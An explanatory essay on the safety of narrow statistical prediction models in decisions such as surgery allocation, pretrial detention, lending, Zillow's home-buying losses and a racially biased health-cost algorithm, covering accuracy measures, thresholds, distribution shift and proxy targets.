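# The safety of narrow predictive models in consequential decisions

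## How a prediction becomes a decision

A narrow predictive model is a statistical model that learns from past records to predict one fixed quantity, such as the price of a house, the chance that a borrower defaults or the number of days a patient will stay in hospital. Banks, insurers, hospitals, courts and welfare offices use such models when they decide about loans, premiums, treatment, detention and investigations. The models range from formulas that a clerk could work out by hand to systems that combine thousands of inputs. Each returns a number about one case, which a person or a rule then turns into an action. Whether that action is safe depends partly on the number's accuracy and partly on choices that people make before and after the model computes it.

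### From records to action

Someone first has to choose the target, the quantity that the model will predict. In *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues worked through an example from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. About 500,000 Medicare patients a year receive a new hip or knee. The operation relieves pain for life, but recovery takes months, so a patient who dies soon afterwards benefits very little. The economists therefore chose death between one and twelve months after the operation as their target. They excluded deaths in the first month because the surgery itself may cause those, and they wanted to predict how long the patient would live regardless of the surgery.

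Records often don't contain the quantity of interest, so developers use a proxy target, a recorded quantity that stands in for it, such as arrests for crimes. Earlier decisions can also leave gaps in the records. For example, a lender learns who repays only among the people it lent to, a problem known as selective labels.

Fitting the model means searching a family of possible formulas for the one with the smallest average error. With *n* past cases, each with inputs *x* and a known outcome *y*, Kleinberg and colleagues write the search as

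$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda R(f)$$

The first term is the sum of the squared errors on the old cases. The second term penalizes formulas that would vary a lot from one sample of records to the next. Suppose an ordinary regression estimates the weight of one input as 1, give or take 0.001, and the weight of another as 4, give or take 10. The second estimate is mostly noise, and a formula that shrinks it towards zero will usually predict new cases better, even though it fits the old ones slightly worse. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers choose it by holding back part of the data, fitting the formula to the rest with different values of λ, and checking which value gives the best predictions on the held-back part.

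The chosen formula has the lowest total error across all cases, with each case weighted equally, so it is the best one on average. It can still make large errors on rare kinds of cases, because those errors add little to the total.

For the surgery example, the team fitted a model that returns a probability, using 65,395 operations and 3,305 variables from insurance claims dated before the surgery. They tested it on another 32,695 operations. Between one and twelve months after surgery, 4.2 percent of all patients died, compared with 24.2 percent of the tenth with the highest scores. For the riskiest 1 percent, the paper gives 56 percent in its text but 43.5 percent in its table. The threshold is the score above which the user acts. In this case the team simulated the action, taking operations away from the riskiest tenth and giving them to eligible patients of median risk. Across all of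 Medicare, this swap would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect 158 million dollars, but it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died in that period.

### Measures of accuracy

That last figure is large even though the model ranks patients well, because ranking is only one of several properties that people loosely call accuracy.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks cases. It is the probability that a random case in which the event occurred has a higher score than a random case in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. There is no agreed value that counts as good enough. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), a critique by researchers at Princeton University and Microsoft Research, cites a report on the hiring software of the company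 HireVue, with values from 0.68 to 0.81. Wang and colleagues note that the report offers no evidence for treating anything above 0.60 as fairly good. At 0.60, the model puts four pairs in ten in the wrong order, compared with five in ten for guessing.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every predicted probability by ten leaves it unchanged, even though the results are useless as probabilities. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, reveals this problem. If a model is calibrated, the event occurs in 20 percent of the cases to which it assigns a 20 percent probability. But calibration alone is easy to achieve. A model that assigns every case the average risk is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't distinguish people at higher risk from those at lower risk.

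Once there is a threshold, three further quantities matter. Sensitivity is the share of true events that the model flags. The false alarm rate is the share of cases without the event that it flags anyway. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event occurs. Together they fix the positive predictive value, or PPV, which is the share of flagged cases in which the event really occurs:

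$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + \text{false alarm rate} \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

A model's precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags. For example, a hypothetical model with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent is applied to 10,000 cases in two places that differ only in how common the event is.

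| Base rate | Events | Events flagged | Non-events flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 40 | 995 | 4% |

The model ranks cases equally well in both places, so its AUROC is the same, but in the second, 96 of every 100 flags are false. A seller can therefore quote an accurate AUROC for a product even when almost all of its flags will be wrong at the buyer's site.

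### Where to set the threshold

Whether 96 false flags in 100 are too many depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let *p* be the probability of the event, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss, and count correct decisions as free. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, since it is a mistake only if the event was not coming. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Acting is the cheaper course when

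$$p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1+9), or 0.1. Nine in ten cases that score just above it will be false alarms, but this threshold still minimizes total harm. A low PPV may mean that someone judged misses to be much worse than false alarms, or that nobody compared the two, so it does not by itself show that the model is bad.

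The derivation assumes that *p* is calibrated. If a model returns double the true probability, a threshold of 0.1 triggers action at a true risk of 0.05, which is right only if a miss is nineteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

The threshold of 0.1 also assumes that the action works. Suppose it prevents the harm in only a third of the cases where harm would otherwise occur. Acting on a true case then reduces the loss by an average of 3 units instead of 9, and the threshold rises to 1/(1+3), or 0.25. The model's output doesn't include the action's effect. Estimating that effect requires an experiment, or further assumptions in addition to data on past outcomes.

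Many users skip the calculation and set the threshold by capacity, flagging as many cases as they have staff or money for. Their choice still implies a judgment about how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. In the Medicare simulation, about 3.7 people have an operation postponed for every futile operation averted, so the change is worthwhile only if a futile operation is at least 3.7 times as bad as a postponed one. Kleinberg and colleagues report both counts but don't compare the two harms.

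### When the data change

Each of these measures describes a model's performance on a particular set of cases. A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. It can occur in the inputs, the base rate, or the relation between inputs and outcome.

Wang and colleagues give the Ohio Risk Assessment System, a tool for scoring defendants, as an example of a shift in the inputs. Its developers built and validated it on a small sample of defendants in Ohio, but jurisdictions across the United States use it. The tool may still work elsewhere if the same characteristics carry the same risk there. But it will also score kinds of people who were rare or absent in the sample, and its scores for them will be extrapolations.

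A larger sample does not protect against a shift in the base rate. The Public Safety Assessment, another pretrial tool, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some of the places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, and Wang and colleagues conclude that its thresholds lead courts there to detain too many people. Suppose a model trained on data with a base rate of 5 percent gives someone a risk of 20 percent. If the base rate where the model is used is 0.5 percent and everything else is equal, the correct figure under Bayes' rule is about 2.3 percent. A user with a threshold of 10 percent would still act, even though the person's risk is less than a quarter of that threshold.

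The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change, so that the same inputs lead to a different outcome. Upstart, a US company that scores loan applicants with machine learning, warns that it cannot assure accurate predictions "under adverse economic conditions". An applicant with unchanged income and debts is a worse risk when employers are laying people off. This kind of shift is the hardest to correct, because developers need new outcomes to learn how the relation has changed, and loan outcomes can take years to arrive. When the relation has held, developers can often correct for new inputs or a new base rate by re-weighting the old records.

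### The broken leg

Even when the population has not changed, a model can go wrong on a single case because its inputs leave out something decisive about that case. The standard example comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 compared expert judgement with statistical formulas. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the injury will drop the prediction, while the formula's output stays the same because the injury is not one of its inputs.

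A model has no context in the sense that its output is an average over all cases with the same inputs. Suppose it gives a man a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. The prediction may still be perfectly calibrated, meaning that nine in ten men with his inputs do go. Adding an input for broken legs would help little, since past records contain too few of them to estimate a weight, and the next exception will have a different cause.

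An expert should not always have the last word over a formula, because an override helps only if the expert is right more often than the formula in the cases where the two disagree. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg, the injury is an unusually good reason to overrule the formula. Anyone can see it, and it will almost certainly keep him at home. Most reasons experts have for departing from a score are weaker, such as an impression from an interview or a detail that the formula has already counted.

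Experts' predictions are, on average, less accurate than those of a formula or other fixed procedure. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled studies of human health and behaviour that compared the two. The mechanical methods were about 10 percent more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, so in more than half they had no substantial lead. The finding concerns how to combine information once someone has gathered it, and people still have plenty to do in gathering it. The studies compared predictions, and a decision based on the better prediction could still do harm.

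### Is a good prediction enough?

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that for an important class of decisions it is. They ask the reader to compare two people who care about rain. One faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance; the other sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella. The first needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The second needs only a forecast. Write *Y* for the outcome, $X_0$ for the decision and π for the payoff. The effect of the decision on the payoff then splits in two:

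$$\frac{d\pi}{dX_0} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y) + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}$$

The first term is the decision's value at a given outcome, and evaluating it requires predicting *Y*. The second term is the value the decision has because it changes the outcome, and evaluating it requires causal knowledge. For an umbrella, the second term is zero because carrying one does not affect the weather. A rain dance has a first term of zero, since its only use would be to bring rain.

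Joint replacement is an umbrella problem on this account, because its value depends on how long the patient will live regardless of the surgery. The economists anticipated the objection that the riskiest patients might also have the most to gain. They checked visits for joint pain, physical therapy and joint injections, and none varied significantly with predicted risk. Their other examples of umbrella problems include pretrial detention, teacher hiring, health inspections, help for high-risk young people, and lending.

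Wang and colleagues reply that very few real problems are like the umbrella. In their review, they found none where one could pick the best intervention without causal modelling, and they say that some of the problems on the economists' list clearly need it. They raise seven objections to what they call predictive optimization, which is using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and making decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. The definition excludes traffic forecasts and software that picks which districts to patrol, because neither makes decisions about individuals. It also excludes software that only applies hand-written rules.

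- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student who is likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city will gain little from a programme meant to keep students enrolled. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome, as when a high bail makes reoffending more likely.
- The target differs from what the decision-maker cares about.
- The training data rarely match the setting of use.
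- Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method, in part because some of them, such as crimes on the spur of the moment, have no earlier trace in the data.
- Performance differs between groups, and adjusting the algorithm does not cure the difference.
- People need a way to contest decisions, which takes explanations, access to data and staff to review appeals. All of that eats into the savings that developers promise.
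- People adapt to the score. One proposal would have allocated donor kidneys by predicted years of life after the transplant. It would have weakened patients' reasons to look after their kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed younger would have been likelier to get a transplant.

At its core, the objection about groups follows from the PPV formula. If two groups have base rates of 20 and 40 percent, and a model has a sensitivity of 60 percent and a PPV of 50 percent in both, its false alarm rate must be 15 percent in the first group and 40 percent in the second. A flag is equally likely to be correct in either group, but harmless members of the second group are more than twice as likely to be flagged. No adjustment can equalise the false alarm rates while keeping sensitivity and PPV equal across the groups.

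The team drew the seven objections from past controversies and from working through the steps of building such a system. To test them, the team reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, including *New York Times* stories, papers from a leading machine-learning conference and descriptions of modelling contests. They found 47 possible examples of predictive optimization and picked eight that were still in use, well enough documented and especially consequential, including tools for pre-trial risk, child maltreatment, hiring, lending and life insurance. They then checked each tool against each objection and found concrete or partial evidence for the objection in all 56 pairings.

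Although every cell in the grid is marked, it is limited evidence of how often predictive systems fail in general, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight tools for their consequences. A partial mark can rest on research about a similar product or on their own reasoning, and all seven marks for Velogica, a life-insurance tool, are partial. They attribute many of these to missing disclosure, which is plausible, but missing disclosure doesn't show that a tool causes harm. The grid also doesn't assess human decision-makers, though Wang and colleagues grant that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased. A judge or loan officer without a model also predicts from a proxy and, according to meta-analyses, does so somewhat less accurately.

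The grid does support Wang and colleagues' conclusion about the burden of proof, which is that any application of predictive optimization is illegitimate by default unless its developer shows how it avoids the flaws. Kleinberg and colleagues treat accuracy on held-out cases and simulated benefits as a strong case for using a model. By Wang and colleagues' standard, that evidence would answer perhaps two of the seven objections. The developer would still have to provide evidence about what the intervention does, how the model performs at the new site and how people can appeal.

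The amount of justification needed depends on the use. A travel agency that predicts who is about to book a holiday and sends them advertisements meets the definition but needs little justification. A court that uses predictions to detain people needs much more, because detention is a heavy burden and defendants cannot choose another court. Wang and colleagues also allow that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would either keep the flaws or cause other serious harm.

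## Zillow's purchase of houses at predicted prices

Zillow is a US property website that has published computed estimates of house prices since 2006. From 2018 to 2021 it also bought houses at prices based on such estimates, but closed that business after losing hundreds of millions of dollars. House prices seem well suited to a narrow model in several ways. Records of past sales are plentiful, the sale price is itself the quantity of interest, and the company that acts on a bad prediction bears the loss. But a buyer can lose money even with a model that is right on average, because sellers choose which of its predictions the buyer acts on.

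### Estimate, offer, renovation, resale

The real estate industry calls this business iBuying, short for instant buying. Homeowners usually list a house and wait for a buyer, and many cannot afford their next house until the first one sells. An iBuyer makes a cash offer within about a day, buys the house and then looks for a buyer itself. Opendoor entered the market in 2014, and Zillow followed in April 2018 with Zillow Offers.

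*When Strength Turns Into Weakness* (Gudigantala and Mehrotra, 2024), a teaching case for information systems students, describes how the unit first set its prices. An algorithm estimated a house's value, and Zillow's pricing experts checked the estimate and adjusted it for what they knew of the local market. If the owner accepted, a renovation team worked out the cost of repairs, which Zillow subtracted from its final bid. After the repairs, Zillow put the house up for sale. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) found in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* that iBuyers resold about half of their houses within three months and about three quarters within six.

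Rich Barton became Zillow's chief executive in February 2019 and set a target of 20 billion dollars in annual revenue within three to five years. That meant buying and selling roughly 15,000 houses a quarter. Gudigantala and Mehrotra give these counts from Zillow's financial reports:

| Period | Houses bought | Houses sold |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 686 | 177 |
| 2019 | 6,512 | 4,313 |
| 2020 | 4,162 | 5,337 |
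| Second quarter of 2021 | 3,805 | 2,086 |
| Third quarter of 2021 | 9,680 | 3,032 |

On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would wind the unit down and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It reduced the book value of its houses by about 304 million dollars, because it had bought them in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another 240 to 265 million dollars in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it had yet to buy. Barton explained that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

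The two sums come to as much as 569 million dollars, which *Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021), an article for Stanford's business school, puts at about 30,000 dollars a house. Zillow's revenue from house sales that quarter averaged about 387,000 dollars per house sold, so the shortfall was roughly 8 percent of a typical resale price.

### Why the wrong offers succeed

Suppose an iBuyer's model is unbiased, so that its overestimates and underestimates cancel across all the houses in a city, and the iBuyer offers every owner the estimated price. The model values two houses of the same size, age and postcode at $300,000 each. One overlooks a park and would sell for $315,000. The other is next to a neglected house with noisy occupants and would sell for $285,000. The model's inputs don't include the park or the neighbours, but the owners know about them. The first owner refuses the offer and lists her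 house, and the second accepts. The errors in the two estimates average zero, but the iBuyer has bought only the second house and paid $15,000 too much for it.

Economists call this adverse selection. It occurs when one side of a trade knows more about the goods than the other, so that the offers it accepts are disproportionately the ones that are bad for the other side. The size of the loss depends on the spread of the model's errors. Let *e* be the error as a share of the house's true value, and suppose that it follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If owners accept only when the offer exceeds the true value, the average error on the houses the iBuyer buys is

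$$E[e \mid e > 0] = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.798\,\sigma$$

If the model's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 5 percent, the iBuyer overpays by an average of 4.0 percent on the houses it buys. Testing the model on past sales would not reveal this, because the test would also include houses whose owners would have rejected the offer.

Bidding lower reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. If the iBuyer takes 5 percent off every estimate, only owners whose houses the model overvalues by more than 5 percent will accept. The share of owners who accept falls from 50 percent to 16 percent, and the iBuyer still overpays by an average of 2.6 percent.

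The business is possible because some owners will take less than full value for a quick and certain sale. Suppose they would all give up as much as 4 percent, and the iBuyer bids 4 percent below its estimates. Owners then accept whenever the estimate is too high, as before. The average overestimate of 4.0 percent cancels the discount, so the iBuyer pays full value on average for houses that it still has to repair, finance and sell. If the standard deviation of its errors were 2 percent, it would keep 2.4 points of the 4-point discount.

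These examples overstate the effect to the extent that owners misjudge what their own houses are worth. But an error of 5 percent may be too low. Zillow reported in 2022 that the median error of its public estimate, the Zestimate, was 2.4 percent for houses on the market and 7.49 percent for houses off it. An iBuyer mostly bids on off-market houses, since it offers sellers a way to avoid listing. If the errors were normally distributed, a median of 7.49 percent would correspond to a standard deviation of about 11 percent, and the average overpayment in the first example would be almost 9 percent. Zillow's offers originally drew on more than the Zestimate, including an expert's review, so their errors were probably smaller.

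### What iBuyers' transactions show

Buchak and colleagues, four finance economists, looked for adverse selection in property records from 2013 to 2018. The records cover Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County near Atlanta, where iBuyers were active, and include more than 6,000 purchases and sales by iBuyers.

iBuyers' average gross spread, the difference between what they paid for a house and what they sold it for, was about 5 percent of the purchase price. Most of it came from paying 3.6 percent less than other buyers paid for comparable houses, or about 9,000 dollars on an average house. The rest came from selling for 1.6 percent more than other sellers did. The spread excludes the fees iBuyers charge sellers and is measured before the costs of renovation, financing, labour and taxes. Because it comes from completed deals, it already reflects any adverse selection the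 iBuyers suffered, so deducting the 4.0 percent in the worked example would count adverse selection twice. But the two figures are similar in size, so an iBuyer that misjudged the selection by a few percentage points could lose most of its spread.

To find out whether iBuyers avoided houses that are hard to price, the economists used sales from 2006 to 2012, before iBuyers existed, to fit a formula that predicted a house's price from features such as its size, age and lot. They then worked out which kinds of house tended to sell for prices far from the formula's. Even in the areas where they operated, iBuyers bought none of the quarter of houses that were hardest to price. They also earned less on the harder-to-price houses they did buy. Both results fit adverse selection, but the second is stronger evidence, since an iBuyer might avoid unusual houses just because they take longer to sell.

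The economists then built a search model, a mathematical description of a market in which buyers and sellers take time to find each other. Sellers, only some of whom are in a hurry, can either list their house or sell it to an iBuyer, which closes the deal in 15 days after a quick and imperfect check for hidden defects. The house then stands empty, earning nothing, and may develop a leak that nobody notices. The economists chose the model's parameters to reproduce the 2018 data, in which iBuyers had about 5 percent of the market, and then changed each parameter separately.

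If the iBuyer can no longer tell good houses from bad ones, its share falls to just above 1 percent. More careful inspection would not easily fix this, because taking 10 days longer to close also pushes the share below 1 percent. At 90 days, about the time an ordinary listing takes, the share is zero. The iBuyer has to be both fast and accurate, but thorough inspection slows the purchase, and sellers are paying for speed.

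Tomasz Piskorski, one of the four, writes in an article for Columbia Business School that a valuation error just above 5 percent of a house's value can be enough to make the iBuyer's market share collapse. This result comes from changing a parameter in a model fitted to firms that had picked easy houses, and nobody has observed that collapse directly. The iBuyer in the model loses market share because it allows for adverse selection and lowers its bids, so it buys fewer houses. Its finances don't collapse, since it would have to keep buying to make large losses.

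The model also gives a reason why 2021 was a bad year to expand. When the economists simulated a market in which ordinary listings sell in about 30 days, the iBuyer's share dropped almost to zero, and about 80 percent of the houses that passed its check had hidden defects. Owners gain little from a fast offer when everyone can sell fast, so those who still accept are mostly owners who were offered too much. In June 2021 the typical listing found a buyer in under 30 days in roughly 67 percent of US metropolitan areas, compared with 5 percent a year earlier. Buchak and colleagues made this argument in a 2022 revision, after Zillow had left the market.

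### Forecasting the price at resale

Barton instead blamed the difficulty of predicting prices months ahead. An iBuyer faces this problem even if it estimates today's value perfectly. Gudigantala and Mehrotra point out that Zillow measured the Zestimate's accuracy by comparing the estimate on the day a house sold with the sale price. This tests estimates of current value, but an iBuyer needs to know the value on the day of resale, which depends on mortgage rates, local demand and repair costs in the meantime. The resale date is also uncertain, and the later it is, the larger the likely error.

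Without adverse selection, errors about individual houses largely cancel as a firm buys more of them. If each error has a standard deviation of 5 percent and the errors are independent, the average error over the 9,680 houses Zillow bought in the third quarter has a standard deviation of 5/√9,680, or about 0.05 percent. But if the forecast for the whole market is 3 percent too high, the firm overpays by 3 percent on every house, and its total loss grows with each purchase. When the market turns, the relation between a house's features and its future price changes, and old sales cannot correct for this kind of distribution shift.

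Adverse selection can also make market-wide errors worse. A buyer wins more of the houses it bids on when its forecast is too high than when it is too low, so over a year it will do most of its buying in the months when its forecast is too high. Zillow's shareholders, who sued the company after the closure, describe a sequence like this. *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*, published by Law Street Media, reports their allegation that Zillow missed its purchase targets in June 2021 because its algorithms had underestimated how fast prices were rising. In the third quarter, Zillow bought more than twice as many houses as in the second, at prices it soon had to write down. Either a forecasting error that changed direction or a deliberate decision to pay more would produce that pattern.

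### Did the model or the managers cause the loss?

Gudigantala and Mehrotra argue that the managers were more to blame than the model. By early 2021 Zillow was far behind its growth target, and it started Project Ketchup to buy houses faster. It used the Zestimate as its cash offer for some houses and stopped its pricing experts from changing the algorithm's figures. It sometimes bid thousands of dollars above the computed price, and it cut its fee to 1 percent, while Opendoor charged 5 percent. Gudigantala and Mehrotra rely largely on press reports for these details.

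The shareholders make similar allegations. They claim that purchasing managers added "overlays" of as much as 7 percent to the algorithm's prices, according to *Jaeger v Zillow Group Inc* (2024), the order in which a federal court in Washington State let them sue as a class. The *Zillow amended complaint* alleges that executives had concluded the model was pricing houses too low for the current market and that Zillow was losing volume as a result. Zillow's lawyers replied that securities law does not protect investors from unforeseeable events or from risks the company had disclosed, as National Mortgage Professional reported in *Zillow Seeks Dismissal Of Consolidated Class Action Lawsuit* (2022). The court's order did not decide which side is right about the facts.

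In the worked example, if the iBuyer applies an overlay that adds 7 percent to every estimate, 92 percent of owners accept instead of 50 percent, and the average overpayment rises from 4.0 to 7.8 percent. That is close to the actual shortfall of roughly 8 percent, but it is weak evidence that overlays caused the shortfall. Seven percent is the alleged maximum, and larger valuation errors or a wrong market forecast could produce the same total.

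Both parts of Project Ketchup weakened the unit's protection against adverse selection, although one followed the model more closely and the other departed from it. A pricing expert who lowers a bid because of something particular about a house or its street is using context that the model lacks. An overlay also overrides the model, but it does so uniformly and adds no information about any individual house. The overlay might still have been reasonable if the model was lagging behind a rising market. Even then, the managers were replacing the model's forecast of the market with their own at a time when they also needed more houses.

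Zillow Group's own announcement partly supports the rival account. The unit's revenue fell short of expectations because the company could not renovate and resell houses fast enough. Gudigantala and Mehrotra attribute the backlog to a national labour shortage and the speed of Zillow's buying. When Zillow then cut its renovation budgets, some contractors gave its projects low priority or stopped working for it. The model did not cause these delays, but each one meant Zillow had to forecast prices further ahead.

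The best evidence that the model was not solely to blame comes from other iBuyers, which faced the same market with similar technology. Gudigantala and Mehrotra say that none of them had losses like Zillow's in 2021. Buchak and colleagues note that others appear to have bought fewer houses late that year, as they should have under the search model. Amit Seru, another of the four economists, told Kiger that Zillow had also moved into less standard houses and bid above its model's predictions for standard ones.

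Other iBuying companies have also struggled. Redfin, another property company, closed its iBuying programme in 2022. Piskorski reports that Opendoor has consistently lost money, with profit margins generally between −5 and −15 percent of revenue, though he adds that young companies can take a long time to become profitable. According to Inman, in *Offerpad bets on AI to deliver higher-quality seller leads*, Opendoor bought 3,609 houses in the first quarter of 2025 and reduced its loss, but by June its shares had traded below one dollar for 30 business days in a row and the Nasdaq exchange had sent it a warning. The managers' decisions are a plausible reason why Zillow lost so much so quickly, but Opendoor's record gives little reason to think that more cautious managers would have made the business profitable.

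## Predicting health costs in place of health needs

Unlike Zillow, health systems cannot train a model on the quantity they care about, because no record exists of how much medical help a person needs. Many in the US instead choose patients for extra care by their predicted cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, a 2019 study in *Science* by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined one widely used commercial model of this kind. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. According to the AI Incident Database's *Black patients* page, the maker was reportedly Optum, a health services company. SCAN Health Plan's slides about the study, *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, put the software's use at 70 million patients a year.

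### How patients qualified

Health systems use the score to fill places in care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The places are expensive, so they should go to the patients who will benefit most. Estimating benefit is a causal problem, and health systems avoid it by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. That assumption turns the choice into what Kleinberg and colleagues would call an umbrella problem, one that requires only a prediction. The developers then trained the model to predict cost as a proxy for need, so its output is two steps removed from the benefit that should decide who gets a place.

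Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all in primary care at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The model used one year's insurance claims to score each patient for the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of scores for the programme. For those above the 55th, it asked the patient's own doctor to consider the programme.

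The team had both the scores and the medical records, which outside researchers rarely get for a commercial product. They could therefore check whether patients with equal scores were equally healthy. If *R* is the score and *Y* is a measure of health, an unbiased score satisfies

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{white}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}]$$

This tests calibration within each group, using health instead of cost as the outcome. The main measure of health was the number of active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or hypertension. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and white patients had 3.8.

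The averages for the whole sample show how this could happen:

| Yearly average | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Score (percentile) | 50 | 52 |
| Cost | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Active chronic conditions | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Black patients had 58 percent more chronic conditions than white patients, but their care cost only 12 percent more. They had fewer outpatient visits and almost twice as many emergency visits, which fits the team's explanation that unequal access to care reduces spending on Black patients.

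### From 17.7 to 46.5 percent

Of the patients above the 97th percentile, 17.7 percent were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that the share would be 46.5 percent if Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill. Their simulation compares a white patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it, and swaps the two if the Black patient has more chronic conditions. It repeats this until the patients at the cut-off are equally ill. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints these steps for a data science course.

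*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes the 46.5 percent as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. But the simulation sorted patients by the health that the hospital later recorded, not by a new model's predictions. No model would have those records when it computes the scores. A model trained to predict a closer measure of need would still make errors, and might select a different mix of patients.

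The simulation also counts every condition equally, so well-controlled hypertension weighs as much as kidney failure. It holds the number of places fixed and doesn't estimate how much the programme would help anyone. It covers only automatic selection, whereas the actual programme also took patients referred by doctors. In that programme, 18.2 percent of patients were Black, so the doctors' judgement seems to have changed the racial mix very little.

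The shift is large in absolute terms. If the top 3 percent corresponds to about 3,000 of the sample's 100,000 yearly scores, roughly 860 places move from white to Black patients. The chance of automatic selection rises from 4.5 to 11.7 percent for Black patients and falls from 2.8 to 1.8 percent for white patients.

Comparing selection rates, a common fairness check, would not have revealed the problem. Black patients accounted for 12 percent of the yearly scores and 17.7 percent of those above the cut-off, so an auditor might conclude that the model favoured them. Equalising the rates would have reduced their share of patients above the cut-off to 12 percent. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, make the same objection to equal rates in lung cancer screening. In their data, 74 percent of Black people and 62 percent of white people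 had a risk above the recommended threshold of 2 percent. Screening both groups at the white rate would raise the threshold for Black people to about 2.6 percent and exclude some who stood to benefit.

### An accurate model of the wrong quantity

The model predicted costs accurately, according to the SCAN Health Plan slides. A developer who tested it on held-out patients would have compared predicted costs with actual costs and found nothing wrong.

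Suppose a health system spends $1,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in group A and $700 per condition on equally ill patients in group B. It admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $5,000, and its model predicts cost without error. A patient in group A qualifies with five conditions, but a patient in group B needs eight, because seven conditions cost only $4,900.

More data would not change these cut-offs, because they follow from the true costs. Better inputs can even create the gap between the groups. Suppose the groups are equally large at every level of illness and the model's only input is the number of conditions. Its best prediction is $850 per condition for everyone, and patients in both groups qualify with six conditions. If the developer adds last year's spending as an input, the model can distinguish the groups. Its errors disappear, and the cut-off moves to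 five conditions for one group and eight for the other.

The ratio in this example is close to the ratio at the hospital, where costs were about $6,300 per chronic condition for white patients and $4,400 for Black patients. That comparison is crude because the cost totals also include care for things other than chronic conditions.

Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Together they looked for variables that could replace cost, and built a version that combined predicted cost with the number of active chronic conditions a patient was predicted to have. This version reduced the bias by 86 percent by one measure, which is good evidence that the choice of target caused most of the gap. The reduction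 doesn't show that patients' health improved, which would depend on what the programme did for the people it newly admitted.

### Testing a target before training

Developers could have found this problem before fitting a model by first stating the aim of the decision without reference to the available data, for example "give nurses' time to the patients whose health will improve most from it". They could then have listed the measures that might stand in for that aim, and asked how each one gets into the records and whose need it understates.

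| Candidate measure | Source | Patients whose need it understates |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | Insurance claims | People who receive less care for the same illness |
| Active chronic conditions | Diagnosis codes | People who rarely see a doctor, or who have one severe illness |
| Laboratory values, such as blood sugar | Test results | People whom nobody has tested |
| Emergency visits | Insurance claims | People who are seriously ill but stable, or who live far from a hospital |

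Developers can check many of these suspicions without a model, by finding people in old records who have the same value on one measure and comparing them on the others. In the worked example, patients who cost about $5,000 have five conditions in group A and seven in group B.

None of the four measures is safe for everyone. The 2019 study used the number of chronic conditions to measure illness, but doctors can only diagnose the patients they see. Since Black patients had fewer outpatient visits, the true gap in illness may have been larger than one condition. A target that seems closer to the aim can also fail. Some lung cancer models predict how many years of life a person would gain from screening, which is closer to the benefit of screening than the person's chance of having cancer is. But Black Americans have a lower average life expectancy, partly because of income and where they live.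 Coots and colleagues report the concern that such a model would reproduce those disadvantages instead of measuring what screening can do.

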